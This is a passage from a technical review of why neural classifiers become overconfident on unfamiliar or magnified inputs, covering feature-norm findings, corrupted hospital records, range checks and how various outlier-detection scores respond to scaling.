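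Finally, the theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it excludes inputs scaled beyond that length. Because the network has no biases, allowing inputs up to length B would multiply the bound by B, so no single bound holds for inputs of every length.

### How both results can be true

In a bias-free ReLU network, the output for an input equals the input's length times the output for the unit vector in the same direction. The network's features scale the same way. The gain is the feature norm divided by the input length. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs tend to have a low gain, while Hein and colleagues proved what happens as the length grows without limit. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference.

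| Input | Length | Gain | Feature norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar image | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Training image, magnified fivefold | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar image, magnified fivefold | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |

At ordinary size, the unfamiliar image has much smaller features than the training image. Magnifying the training image by any amount makes its features larger than usual, because it keeps its familiar direction and high gain. The unfamiliar image has to be magnified more than threefold before its features are larger than those of an ordinary training image. An image with low gain therefore needs more magnification to reach high confidence, but it will reach it unless the gain is exactly zero or the top classes tie.

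In a network with biases, magnifying the input also removes the cause of the drift. Predictions approach the best constant because the input's signal is weak compared with the biases, and magnification strengthens the signal without changing the biases. Suppose an outlier's signal creates a gap of 0.2 between two logits, and the biases add nothing to the gap. The confidence is 0.55, compared with 0.993 for a training input with a gap of 5. If the outlier is magnified thirtyfold and its signal grows in proportion, its gap rises to 6 and its confidence to 0.998.

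The two results are therefore compatible, and neither determines how a network treats a particular outlier. That depends on whether the outlier's gain is low enough to offset any unusual length. Measurements on trained networks show that sometimes it is not.

### Valid images with high confidence

Hein and colleagues reported the average confidence of their four normally trained classifiers on familiar images, other image collections and noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then smoothed it and stretched its contrast to the full valid range. The last column gives the results for the noise images they adjusted to raise confidence.

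| Training set | Test images | Other image collections | Noise | Adjusted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2% to 82.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2% to 73.2% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8% to 80.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1% to 59.2% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Every kind of outlier except the adjusted noise got lower average confidence than the test images, as Kang and colleagues predict. But the outputs for outliers were still far from the best constant prediction, which would have a confidence of 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100.

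The CIFAR-10 network was also more confident on noise than on any other image collection, including the house numbers of SVHN, where its confidence was 80.0%. Noise looks less like the training photographs than other photographs do, so confidence did not fall steadily with unfamiliarity. A threshold that accepted 95% of test images also accepted 81.8% of the noise images. The digit classifier fits the prediction better, because its confidence was lowest on noise and highest on handwritten letters, which resemble digits.

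Hein and colleagues also magnified uniform noise and then clipped it, setting every pixel brighter than white to white, so the results were valid images. Each of the four normally trained networks classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence. Clipping changes an image's direction as well as its length, so these images are no longer multiples of the original noise. They still show that a network can be confident on valid images that look nothing like its training data, even without a search for the most damaging pixel changes.

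Hein and colleagues measured confidence rather than feature norms, and features of ordinary length can also produce high confidence if they point clearly towards one class. Kang and colleagues measured feature size in two cases where their prediction failed. In one, they changed digits slightly in the direction that most increased a classifier's loss. The altered digits had larger features than the originals in every layer, and the classifier's predictions moved away from the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues suggest that changing inputs this way aligns the features with the weights, which is the opposite of what usually happens with unfamiliar inputs.

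The other case, which involved no search, was a network that had learned to estimate people's ages from portraits. It behaved as predicted when Kang and colleagues blurred the portraits. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the features in an inner layer grew instead, and the estimated ages rose. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network used uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. The length of the input may also have contributed, because blurring lowers contrast and so shortens a standardised image vector, whereas extreme pixels usually lengthen it. But length can't be the whole explanation, because added noise usually lengthens CIFAR-10 images too, and their features shrank.

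### Large activations in single units

Even ordinary photographs can produce unusually large activations if they show things outside the network's training classes. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) examined the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet photographs, the average activation was nearly the same in every unit. For photographs of plants and animals from outside ImageNet's classes, it varied widely between units, with sharp peaks in some. The same happened with two sets of scenes, a set of textures and random noise.

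An outlier can activate a few units strongly and still have a smaller feature norm than an ordinary input if its other activations are weak. Suppose an ordinary input activates each of 100 units at 0.5, giving a feature norm of 5. An outlier that activates five units at 2 and the other 95 at 0.1 has a norm of 4.6. With ten units at 2 and 90 at 0.1, the norm is 6.4. Sun and colleagues studied individual units, so their observation is compatible with both cases.

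To test whether the peaks harm detection, they capped every activation at a level that 90% of ordinary activations stay below. In the example, a cap of 1 leaves the ordinary input unchanged but reduces the norms of the two outliers to 2.4 and 3.3. In the real network, the cap reduced the share of outliers that passed at the 95% setting from 58.4% to 31.4% with the energy score, which combines all the logits into one number. With plain confidence, the share fell only from 67.0% to 58.3%. The gain was also much smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-10, where the share fell from 35.6% to 32.9% with the energy score.

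Sun and colleagues trace the peaks partly to the stored averages that batch normalisation uses at test time. When they replaced these with averages from a batch of outliers, the peaks disappeared and the AUROC for the plants and animals rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. A working detector could not use this method, since it requires knowing which inputs are outliers. Networks with other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on outliers, so batch normalisation is not the only cause.

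These results complicate the filtering account. An outlier can strongly activate a few units that matter for the classification even when its pixel values are ordinary.

### The absence of familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that detectors based on logits work by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. It found that inputs with smaller feature norms had fewer strongly activated features. Most of the drop in logits for new kinds of objects came from features that normally respond to objects from the training classes.

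The hypothesis would also explain why filtering fails on outliers that combine familiar features with something new. For example, a familiar object beside an unfamiliar one may still produce a normal feature norm. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore require an ordinary input to have the familiar features and no unfamiliar ones.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the size of the activations directly as an outlier score. It attributes the smaller norms of unfamiliar images to training, since cross-entropy rewards large features only for training images. It also acknowledges that unrecognisable or deliberately altered images can activate the network's filters.

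The method chooses which block of layers to measure the norm in, rather than assuming that the last hidden layer is best. It creates artificial outliers from ordinary images and selects the block with the largest ratio between the norms for the ordinary images and the artificial outliers. This avoids using real outliers to choose the block, but the choice could be poor if real outliers activate the network differently from artificial ones.

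### Large pretrained models

The evidence for smaller norms comes largely from convolutional networks of modest size. Park and colleagues (2023) treat the feature norm as equivalent to a confidence score and report that outliers typically have smaller norms than ordinary inputs. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 image models, including large transformers, many of them pretrained on far more images than ImageNet contains. They say that smaller norms were observed mostly in simple networks trained for an unusually long time, and that the pattern does not hold generally.

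Some outliers still produce small features in large models, however. In SwinV2-B, a transformer that Müller and Hein examined closely, a large share of the outliers had comparatively small feature norms. Black and single-colour images also often produced small features in the models they studied, probably because these images have little variation for the network to respond to. The filtering account predicts this result for images without familiar shapes.

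In SwinV2-B, the feature norms of ordinary images varied widely, both within and between classes. If one class has an average norm of 20 and another has an average of 40, an outlier with a norm of 25 is above average for the first class and below average for the second. A small average difference between outliers and ordinary images may therefore be of little use for judging a single input. The norms varied much less in a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, so not all transformers have this spread.

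Layer normalisation could be one reason the older finding doesn't carry over reliably. Many transformers normalise activations just before the output layer, which gives every activation vector the same length, apart from the effect of learned gains and offsets. Some models then average the vectors for different parts of the image, and the average is shorter when those vectors point in different directions. A small feature norm in such a model may be due to differences between parts of the image, rather than to the image containing few familiar features.

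The results for activation peaks are also mixed. Capping the activations improved the energy score in 32 of the 44 models, but it reduced the average share of outliers that passed only from 53.0% to 51.0%. In three standard residual networks, including a ResNet-50, capping made detection worse, and more than 99% of outliers passed. Sun and colleagues had obtained one of their largest improvements with a ResNet-50. Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 was more accurate on ImageNet, at 80.9% against 75.1%, so it was probably trained differently, and the two studies used only partly the same outliers. The response of a network's features to outliers therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its architecture, so a user would have to measure it in each model.

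## Where inputs with extreme values occur

Multiplying a typical photograph's pixel values by a large factor pushes some of them outside the valid range, and Pearce and colleagues rely on such limits when they exclude scaled-up inputs from consideration. But a limit helps only if the classifier behaves well within it. Other inputs, such as laboratory values and dates, can lie far beyond anything in the training data.

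### Magnified noise clipped to valid pixel values

When Hein and colleagues clipped magnified noise to valid pixel values, normally trained networks still classified nearly all of it with more than 95% confidence. The table compares these results with those for ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), their method of rewarding low confidence on noise. The median scaling factors come from their search without clipping.

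| Training set | Median α, normal training | Clipped noise above 95%, normal training | Clipped noise above 95%, ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Their appendix describes the clipped test as similar to the unclipped one but does not give the factors. They probably reused the factor they had found for each image. The choice matters, because a larger α turns more of the image white. For a large image of uniform noise, the effect of clipping is easy to calculate:

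| α | Pixel values that become 1 | Growth in length after clipping | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 1.29 times | 8° |
| 8.1 | 88% | 1.66 times | 26° |
| 28.1 | 96% | 1.71 times | 29° |

At α = 1.5, the median for the digit network, clipping changes little, so the test is still close to pure magnification. At the medians for the colour networks, the clipped image is nearly white with scattered darker specks. As a vector, it is less than twice as long as the original noise and points in a noticeably different direction. The theorem about the limit therefore doesn't explain the colour networks' high confidence on these images, whose magnitude is within the valid range.

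The clipped images also resemble one another. The angle between two images of uniform noise is typically 41°, but it falls to about 9° after magnification by 28.1 and clipping. A result of 99.9% may therefore mostly reflect how a network treats a single kind of image. A network's response to magnified noise is a poor guide to its response to the clipped version. Hein and colleagues report the same median factor of 9.9 for both CIFAR-100 networks, so magnification made them confident equally easily. But the normally trained network almost always gave clipped noise high confidence, while the one trained with ACET never did.

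Overexposing a photograph has a similar effect. The extra light multiplies the brightness of the whole scene, and the camera records everything above its maximum as white. But an overexposed photograph usually keeps some of its original shapes, so we can't tell from the results for noise how often a classifier would be confidently wrong about such a photograph.

### Corrupted hospital records

Abnormal values in hospital records can come from faulty sensors, software bugs or typing errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) simulated such errors in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. The paper's models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Each of the 21,139 stays had 714 features, which were six statistics (such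 as the minimum and the mean) for each of 17 clinical variables over each of seven time periods.

One study multiplied a randomly chosen feature by a factor such as 10 or 1,000 in every test record, checked whether the models were less certain about the altered records, and averaged the results over 30 features. Only a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then reconstructs it, reliably detected the corruption. A large reconstruction error suggests an unusual record. Ensembles became more certain on average when a feature was extreme. The pattern was the same for a set of bank customers, where the models predicted who would leave the bank. More flexible models and smaller training sets still produced confident areas far from the data.

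Meijerink and colleagues partly defend this behaviour. If a model has learned that risk rises with body temperature, it will predict an extremely high risk at 100 °C. No patient has that temperature, but they consider the extrapolation reasonable and describe it as both a strength and a limitation. The defence holds only if the recorded temperature is roughly right. If someone typed 370 instead of 37.0, the patient's temperature is normal and the model's confident prediction of high risk has no basis.

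In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) repeated the test with more models and larger factors. They added eICU, a collection of 38,072 stays from many American hospitals, and kept the 14 clinical variables found in both collections, which gave 588 features. For each model and each factor (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000), they corrupted 100 randomly chosen features one at a time and averaged the AUROC.

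The models included logistic regression, single ReLU networks with and without recalibrated probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout and several ensembles. For most, the AUROC fell as the factor rose and ended far below 50%, whichever uncertainty score Ulmer and colleagues used. A user who relied on these scores would be less likely to notice a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 than one wrong by a factor of 10.

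Four models were exceptions. Two, an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, learn what ordinary records look like instead of predicting deaths. The other two were an anchored ensemble, whose members start from different random anchor points and are penalised for moving away from them, and Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution over each weight. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that these last two did well because their sampled networks disagreed about extreme values. They attribute the disagreement in Bayes by Backprop to underfitting. Bayes by Backprop's AUROC for predicting deaths was only 61% to 63%, compared with 83% to 84% for the anchored ensemble and about 84% to 85% for ordinary networks.

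*Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) also scaled one feature at a time and compared architectures. The table gives the AUROC of plain confidence for eICU and a data set on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

| Data and network | Factor 10 | Factor 100 | Factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, residual network | 47.9% | 30.6% | 13.2% |
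| eICU, transformer | 51.7% | 56.1% | 71.7% |
| Retinopathy, residual network | 25.6% | 15.5% | 10.5% |
| Retinopathy, transformer | 38.4% | 47.3% | 61.8% |

The residual network's features did contain evidence of the corruption. On eICU, the Mahalanobis distance of those features gave an AUROC of 77.8% at a scaling factor of 10 and 93.6% at a factor of 1,000. Several quite different outlier scores levelled off at almost exactly 93.6%, probably because some of the original values were zero. Scaling leaves a zero unchanged, so no detector could separate those records from the originals. If 13% of the values were zero, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 93.5%.

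With the transformers, confidence became more useful for detecting outliers as the scaling factor rose, but at a factor of 10 it was still no better than chance. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to attention and curved activation functions, which break the assumption that the network is piecewise affine. Curved activations alone are an unlikely explanation, since the outputs of GELU and SiLU networks also grow without limit on large inputs. Normalisation layers, which transformers usually contain, are a more likely explanation because they can keep the logits bounded.

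Architecture also mattered for images. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 with a factor of 10, confidence had an AUROC of 14.3% for a fully connected ReLU network and 88.0% for a convolutional residual network.

### Why one extreme value is enough

Ulmer and Cinà proved that one extreme feature can make a ReLU classifier almost certain, and the first layer offers a simpler way to see why. Suppose only feature d is multiplied by α, and write w_d for the column of first-layer weights that belongs to it. The first layer then computes

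$$\alpha x_d\, w_d + \left(W_{\text{rest}}\, x_{\text{rest}} + b\right),$$

where W_rest and x_rest are the remaining weights and features. Nothing inside the brackets depends on α, so the brackets act as a new bias. The network behaves like a smaller one whose only input is αx_d, and that network must eventually enter a final linear region, as any ReLU network does along a ray. From there on, the logit of class c is

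$$f_c = \alpha\, v_{cd}\, x_d + k_c, \qquad k_c = a_c + \sum_{j \neq d} v_{cj}\, x_j.$$

The rest of the patient's record affects only k_c, which stays fixed while the first term grows.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* applies this argument to any group of scaled features, but the condition it states is too weak. It keeps the assumption that V has no identical rows, which is enough when every feature grows. If only some features grow, any two rows must differ in at least one of those features' columns.

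An extreme value leaves confidence unchanged if every class has the same entry in column d, because feature d then raises or lowers all the logits equally. With two classes, the decision boundary is then parallel to that feature's axis. Confidence also stays the same if the network doesn't use the feature, or if the value being multiplied is zero. Zero is the average in standardised data, so if the hospital's software has replaced a missing value with the average, multiplying the standardised feature doesn't change it.

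An invented example shows why moderate corruption can leave the AUROC near 50% and severe corruption can push it close to zero. Suppose h is a patient's standardised heart rate, and the survival logit minus the death logit is 2.45 − 0.4h, where the constant includes the contribution of all the other features.

| Factor | Patient with h = 1 | Patient with h = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | survives, 0.886 | survives, 0.945 |
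| 10 | dies, 0.825 | survives, 0.998 |
| 100 | dies, above 0.9999 | survives, above 0.9999 |

At a factor of 10, the network's confidence has fallen for one patient and risen for the other, so confidence is a poor guide to which records are corrupt. At a factor of 100, the network is more confident on both corrupt records than on either original, and its prediction for the first patient has also changed from survival to death.

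Ensembles help detect outliers only if their members' predictions differ, but networks trained on the same records tend to learn the same sign for the effect of an important feature. When they do, an extreme value of that feature makes them all predict the same answer with high confidence.

The second patient's corrupted heart rate would be 100 standard deviations below average, which in most hospital units is a negative number of beats per minute. Ulmer and colleagues describe standardising the features before corrupting them, so their test probably produced many such impossible values. If a thermometer instead reports Fahrenheit to a system that expects Celsius, every reading shifts in the same direction, and 37 °C arrives as 98.6. With a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, that is 88 standard deviations above normal, although the raw number is less than three times the correct one. Distance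 from the average in standard deviations is therefore a better guide to the danger than the factor by which the raw value is wrong.

### Predictions for distant dates

Correct inputs can also have extreme values. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* studies networks that take a brain scan and a date and classify the person as normal, mildly impaired, or having Alzheimer's disease. Scan values have a limited range, but dates keep increasing. If the time input is the number of years since 2005 and the training data ends in 2008, a scan from 2025 has a time value almost seven times the largest one in training.

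The study trained two networks on records from 2005 to 2008 and tested them on scans of people who returned years later. One network used only the current scan and date, and the other also used the person's earlier scans and disease scores. The study measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence.

| Test period | Test scans | Calibration error, current scan only | Calibration error, with history |
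|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | 257 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2016–2022 | 92 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 2023–2025 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Both networks became overconfident, and the person's history more than halved the error for 2016–2022. But people's brains and the format of the scans had also changed during the gap, so the results don't isolate the effect of the date. A cleaner test would give the network the same scan with different dates. The last row is also based on only eleven people.

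A simulation with synthetic scans avoided some of these problems. The networks learned to predict one of ten disease scores from data from April 2019 to June 2020, and were tested on dates from 2015 to 2024. The network with history was right 78% of the time within the training period. Outside it, accuracy fell to 14% and the calibration error was 0.64. So confidence did not fall along with accuracy, even though the test dates were all less than five years from the training period.

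The evidence supports overconfidence over periods that matter to patients, but not the study's stronger claim that predictions reach their limit within a few years of the observed dates. In a plotted example, nearly all the probability does go to one class, but most predictions had not reached the near-certainty described by the theorem. Average confidence in the simulation was at most 78%, because the difference between average confidence and accuracy can never exceed the calibration error. On the real scans from 2016 to 2022, the network without history gave the correct class a typical probability of 22%, judging by its average log loss of 1.51. It was wrong about most of these scans, so its loss would have been much larger if it had been almost certain each time.

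### What a range check catches and misses

Meijerink and colleagues suggest that hospitals could deal with abnormal values before the data reaches the model. The simplest way is to store the smallest and largest training values of each feature and flag any record with a value outside these ranges. For images, checking that pixels lie between 0 and 1 catches every image whose pixel values have been scaled above 1, but misses all noise clipped to that range.

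False alarms would be affordable in hospital data. If an ordinary new record comes from the same distribution as n training records, the chance that a given feature exceeds the training range is at most 2/(n + 1). Ulmer and colleagues trained on 70% of the eICU stays, or about 26,650, and used 588 features. The check would therefore flag at most

$$588 \times \frac{2}{26{,}651} \approx 4.4\%$$

of ordinary records, which is within the 5% that researchers usually allow. It would catch most values multiplied by 1,000, which are the ones that confidence handles worst.

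However, one corrupt training record can widen a feature's allowed range so much that the same error later passes. Cutting off the most extreme 0.1% of training values at each end would solve this, but an ordinary record would then have 1.2 features outside the limits on average, and the hospital would have to investigate a large share of its patients. Limits set by doctors, such as the lowest and highest temperature a living patient can have, avoid both problems for variables with a clear medical meaning, but are harder to set for a feature like the skew of blood pressure over the first five hours.

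Smaller errors often leave values within the range of the training data. A standardised value of 0.5 becomes 5 when multiplied by 10, and a skewed laboratory feature may well reach 5 in the training data. A weight of 70 kg entered in pounds becomes 154, which is a plausible weight in kilograms. Small factors can also cause overconfidence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used factors of only 2 to 4 for data sets on dried beans and wine, because overconfidence already appeared at that scale.

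Checking each feature separately also limits the length of the whole input only loosely. Suppose every feature ranges from −10 to 10 standard deviations in training. A record with all 588 features at one end of their range passes every check, but it is ten times as long as a typical record. By comparison, an all-white image is only about 1.7 times as long as an image of uniform noise. Bounded ranges therefore restrict magnification much less in data with rare extreme values than in images, so a hospital would also need to check the length of the whole record.

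Some outliers have no extreme values. Ulmer and colleagues removed groups of patients from training, such as women, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and tested whether models flagged them as outliers. The models detected only newborns, and even the autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis, which detected corrupted values, missed the other groups. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the missed patients are scattered among the training patients, although many of their features have different averages. A range check would probably miss them too.

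Such a miss matters less if the predictions are still accurate. When Ulmer and colleagues trained networks on one of the two collections and tested them on the other, the networks still predicted deaths with an AUROC of 87%, so failing to flag the new hospital's patients did little harm. For emergency admissions, most models predicted deaths with an AUROC of only 71% to 74%, and their uncertainty estimates identified these patients barely better than chance. Excluding emergency patients, who make up 87% of the stays in MIMIC-III, also left a much smaller training set. Meijerink and colleagues had better results on the same collection, where their models detected emergency admissions more clearly than any other group. They had given more weight to deaths during training and used more features, and either change could explain the improvement.

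Instead of flagging a record with an out-of-range value, a hospital can clip the value to the nearest allowed one. This has the same weakness as clipping an image. If the software reduces an impossible heart rate of 800 to the highest rate in the training data, the network may still confidently predict death. Clipping dates defeats the purpose of the forecast, because a network trained on scans up to 2008 would treat a scan from 2025 as if it came from 2008. A strict range check would instead flag every prediction that a patient asks for today.

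## How each outlier score responds to magnified features

Both the network and the outlier score affect whether a detector catches an extreme input. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test on eICU records, the Mahalanobis distance detected extreme values that plain confidence missed, although both scores came from the same residual network.

To compare the scores, suppose the output layer has no biases. Multiplying the features z by a factor α > 1 then multiplies every logit f_i by α. Magnifying the input has only approximately this effect, because biases in the hidden layers can also change the direction of the features.

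### Logits and norms

Negative confidence and entropy both use the softmax probabilities. Unless the top logits tie, confidence approaches 1 and entropy approaches 0 as α grows, so both scores approach their minimum, which indicates the most ordinary input possible.

The maximum-logit score skips the softmax and uses −max f_i. The energy score combines all the logits:

$$E(z) = -\ln\left(e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}\right).$$

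Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling for Training-Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, explain that energy came into use because softmax and raw logit scores are prone to overconfidence. But energy is always close to the negative of the largest logit:

$$-\alpha \max_i f_i - \ln K \;\le\; E(\alpha z) \;\le\; -\alpha \max_i f_i.$$

With 1,000 classes, ln K is only 6.9 and stays fixed while the other term grows with α. If the largest logit is positive, a large enough α therefore makes the energy score lower than that of any ordinary input.

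If every logit is negative, magnifying the logits makes the input more outlying by the maximum-logit score, even though confidence rises. Multiplying the logits (−1, −2) by ten lowers the largest from −1 to −10 and raises confidence from 0.731 to above 0.9999. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) describes an ideal outlier as one whose logits are all negative, because no class fits it. The logits can't all be negative if the weight vectors are evenly spaced and equal in length, because the vectors then sum to zero and so do the logits.

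The feature-norm score, −‖z‖, ignores the classes altogether. It becomes −α‖z‖, so a magnified input always looks more ordinary.

### Distances and directions

The Mahalanobis distance compares the features with the centre μ_c of each training class:

$$d(z) = \min_c \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how far the training features spread in each direction. For large α the distance grows in proportion to α. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian density contains half the squared distance, so it grows with α².

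A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a feature vector to its k-th closest training feature vector. If no training vector is longer than R, the score of αz is at least α‖z‖ − R, so it also grows without limit as α increases. Some versions first scale every feature vector to length 1, which removes α. The cosine score, the negative of the largest cosine between z and a class's weight vector, doesn't depend on α either.

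| Outlier score | What happens as α grows | A strongly magnified input looks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative confidence | approaches −1 | more ordinary |
| Entropy | approaches 0 | more ordinary |
| Negative maximum logit | multiplied by α | more ordinary, if the largest logit is positive |
| Energy | close to −α max f_i | more ordinary, if the largest logit is positive |
| Negative feature norm | multiplied by α | more ordinary |
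| Mahalanobis distance | grows in proportion to α | more outlying |
| Negative log of a Gaussian density | grows with α² | more outlying |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | grows in proportion to α | more outlying |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, normalised features | no change | the same |
| Negative cosine similarity | no change | the same |

The table covers large scaling factors. At moderate factors, the distances can fall before they rise, because magnifying small features may move them towards a training class and then past it.

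### One outlier, four scores

An example network has two features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the logits equal the features. The training features cluster around (5, 1) for class 1 and (1, 5) for class 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the ordinary distance to the nearer centre. An outlier has the features (2, 1.5).

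| α | Features | Confidence | Energy | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1.5) | 0.622 | −2.47 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | 0.731 | −4.31 | 2.24 | 0.80 |
| 4 | (8, 6) | 0.881 | −8.13 | 5.83 | 0.80 |
| 10 | (20, 15) | 0.993 | −20.0 | 20.5 | 0.80 |
| Limit that 95% of ordinary inputs meet | | at least 0.84 | at most −3.5 | at most 2.45 | at least 0.86 |

The outlier fails all four tests at its original size. When its features are doubled, it passes the energy and distance tests. At a factor of 4, it passes the confidence and energy tests but fails the distance test by a wide margin. It passes the distance test only at factors between about 1.4 and 2.3, and the confidence test at every factor above 3.35. Only the cosine test flags it at every factor.

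The cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, so it too can miss outliers. An outlier at (0.5, 0.1) points in the same direction as the centre of class 1 but is a tenth as long. Its cosine of 0.98 lets it pass, while its confidence of 0.60 and its distance of 4.6 both mark it as an outlier. If its features are magnified tenfold, it lands exactly on the class centre, where no score computed from these features can distinguish it from a training input.

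### Opposite demands on one threshold

Many detectors rely on outliers having small features, which is true of only some networks. The feature-norm score flags such outliers because their norm is low. A magnified input has a high norm, so it scores as safer than the training data. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because a threshold strict enough to catch the magnified input would also flag nearly every ordinary input.

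A detector would work better with two limits than one, so that it could flag any norm, energy or maximum logit above or below its training range. An upper limit wouldn't work for confidence, because confidence is already close to 1 for easy ordinary inputs.

A detector with both an upper and a lower limit on feature length can still miss an outlier if magnification brings its small features up to normal length. The detector can then identify the outlier only by the direction of its features. Checking both length and direction catches more outliers than checking either alone, but it also raises more false alarms at the same limits.

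### A density that overrides the softmax

A network can also use the density of its features to correct its own confidence. In *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021), an encoder maps the input to a feature vector z with between 4 and 32 entries. A linear layer and a softmax turn z into class probabilities p, as usual. A normalising flow, which is a flexible model of a probability distribution, estimates how dense the training features are around z.

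The network multiplies this density by a constant to get the evidence n, which acts as a number of imaginary training examples that support the prediction. It then averages p with a default prediction:

$$p_{\text{final}} = \frac{n_{\text{prior}}\, p_{\text{prior}} + n\, p}{n_{\text{prior}} + n}.$$

The default gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K and has a weight, n_prior, of K. With ten classes and a softmax confidence of 0.999, the final confidence is 0.990 if the evidence is 990, 0.55 if it is 10, and 0.11 if it is 0.1.

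Charpentier and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the density at the features of αx tends to zero as α grows, for almost every x. The evidence therefore tends to zero as well, and the final prediction tends to the default. The first condition is that the encoder is a ReLU network. The second is that in each linear region, where the encoder computes Vx + a, the rows of V are linearly independent. The third is that the density has bounded derivatives, which rules out infinitely sharp spikes.

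The proof begins, like that of Hein and colleagues, with the fact that every ray eventually stays in one linear region. There the features are αVx + a, so they go to infinity as α grows, unless Vx is zero. As they do, the density must approach zero. If it stayed above some level ε at points farther and farther out, each of those points would have a ball of fixed size around it in which the density was at least ε/2, because the density can't fall abruptly. Infinitely many separate balls would then hold an infinite amount of probability, but the total is 1.

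At this step, the published proof assumes that a density with a total of 1 also has a finite integral along any single line, which isn't true in general when z has more than one entry. The argument with the balls doesn't need this assumption. It also shows that the condition on V is stricter than necessary. If V is not zero, the inputs with Vx = 0 have zero volume, so "almost every x" already excludes them.

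Charpentier and colleagues also prove a weaker result for densities without bounded derivatives. Such a density may keep spiking along the ray, but the fraction of the ray covered by spikes tends to zero. They prove the stronger result directly for Gaussian mixtures and for radial flows, one of the two kinds of flow they used.

This result is consistent with the theorem about overconfidence because the softmax probability p still approaches 1, while its weight in the average approaches zero. If the evidence in the two-feature example is 1,000 at each class centre and falls off with distance like a Gaussian, then at α = 4 the outlier has a softmax confidence of 0.881 and evidence of about 0.00004, so its final confidence is 0.500. At α = 2, the outlier is closer to the training data and its evidence is 82, so its final confidence is 0.73, compared with 0.60 at its original size. This result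 therefore guarantees the limit, but confidence can rise before falling towards it.

### Tests on values outside the normal range

Charpentier and colleagues included inputs without rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1. If the pixels ran from 0 to 255, as in most stored images, these inputs were magnified by 255. The table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the ordinary-sized outliers. The figures are areas under the precision–recall curve, which reflect both the share of outliers a detector finds and the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. Random guessing has no fixed score on this measure, unlike on the AUROC.

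| Network | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, evidence or variance | Unscaled inputs, entropy | Unscaled inputs, evidence or variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.6% | 73.1% | 18.4% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble | 85.3% | 82.5% | 25.3% | 89.2% |
| Natural Posterior Network | 82.3% | 77.8% | 93.7% | 94.9% |

For dropout and the ensemble, entropy works well on house numbers but fails on unscaled inputs, as the formulas predict. The ensemble does well on unscaled inputs when the score is instead the variance between its members' predictions. The Natural Posterior Network does well on unscaled inputs with either score, but is slightly worse than the ensemble on house numbers. Its advantage here is limited to inputs outside the valid range, which Pearce and colleagues consider unimportant for images.

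Part of the reason is that the density depends only on what the encoder keeps. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to recognise shapes would probably miss a change of colour. The theorem doesn't help here because it covers only magnified inputs, not unfamiliar inputs in general.

*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to predict how cells respond when researchers alter a gene, and cites the theorem that evidence declines far from the training data. But its network represents each gene by a vector from a pretrained table, and a new gene's vector is roughly ordinary in size, not magnified. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a new gene will receive low evidence, and this has to be tested by experiment. The paper's experiments do support the score, since discarding the predictions it rated as unreliable made the rest more accurate.

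### Scaling each input on purpose

Some recent detectors multiply the features or logits themselves, by a factor that they compute separately for each input. SCALE, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from the ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{\text{sum of all activations in } z}{\text{sum of the strongest activations in } z},$$

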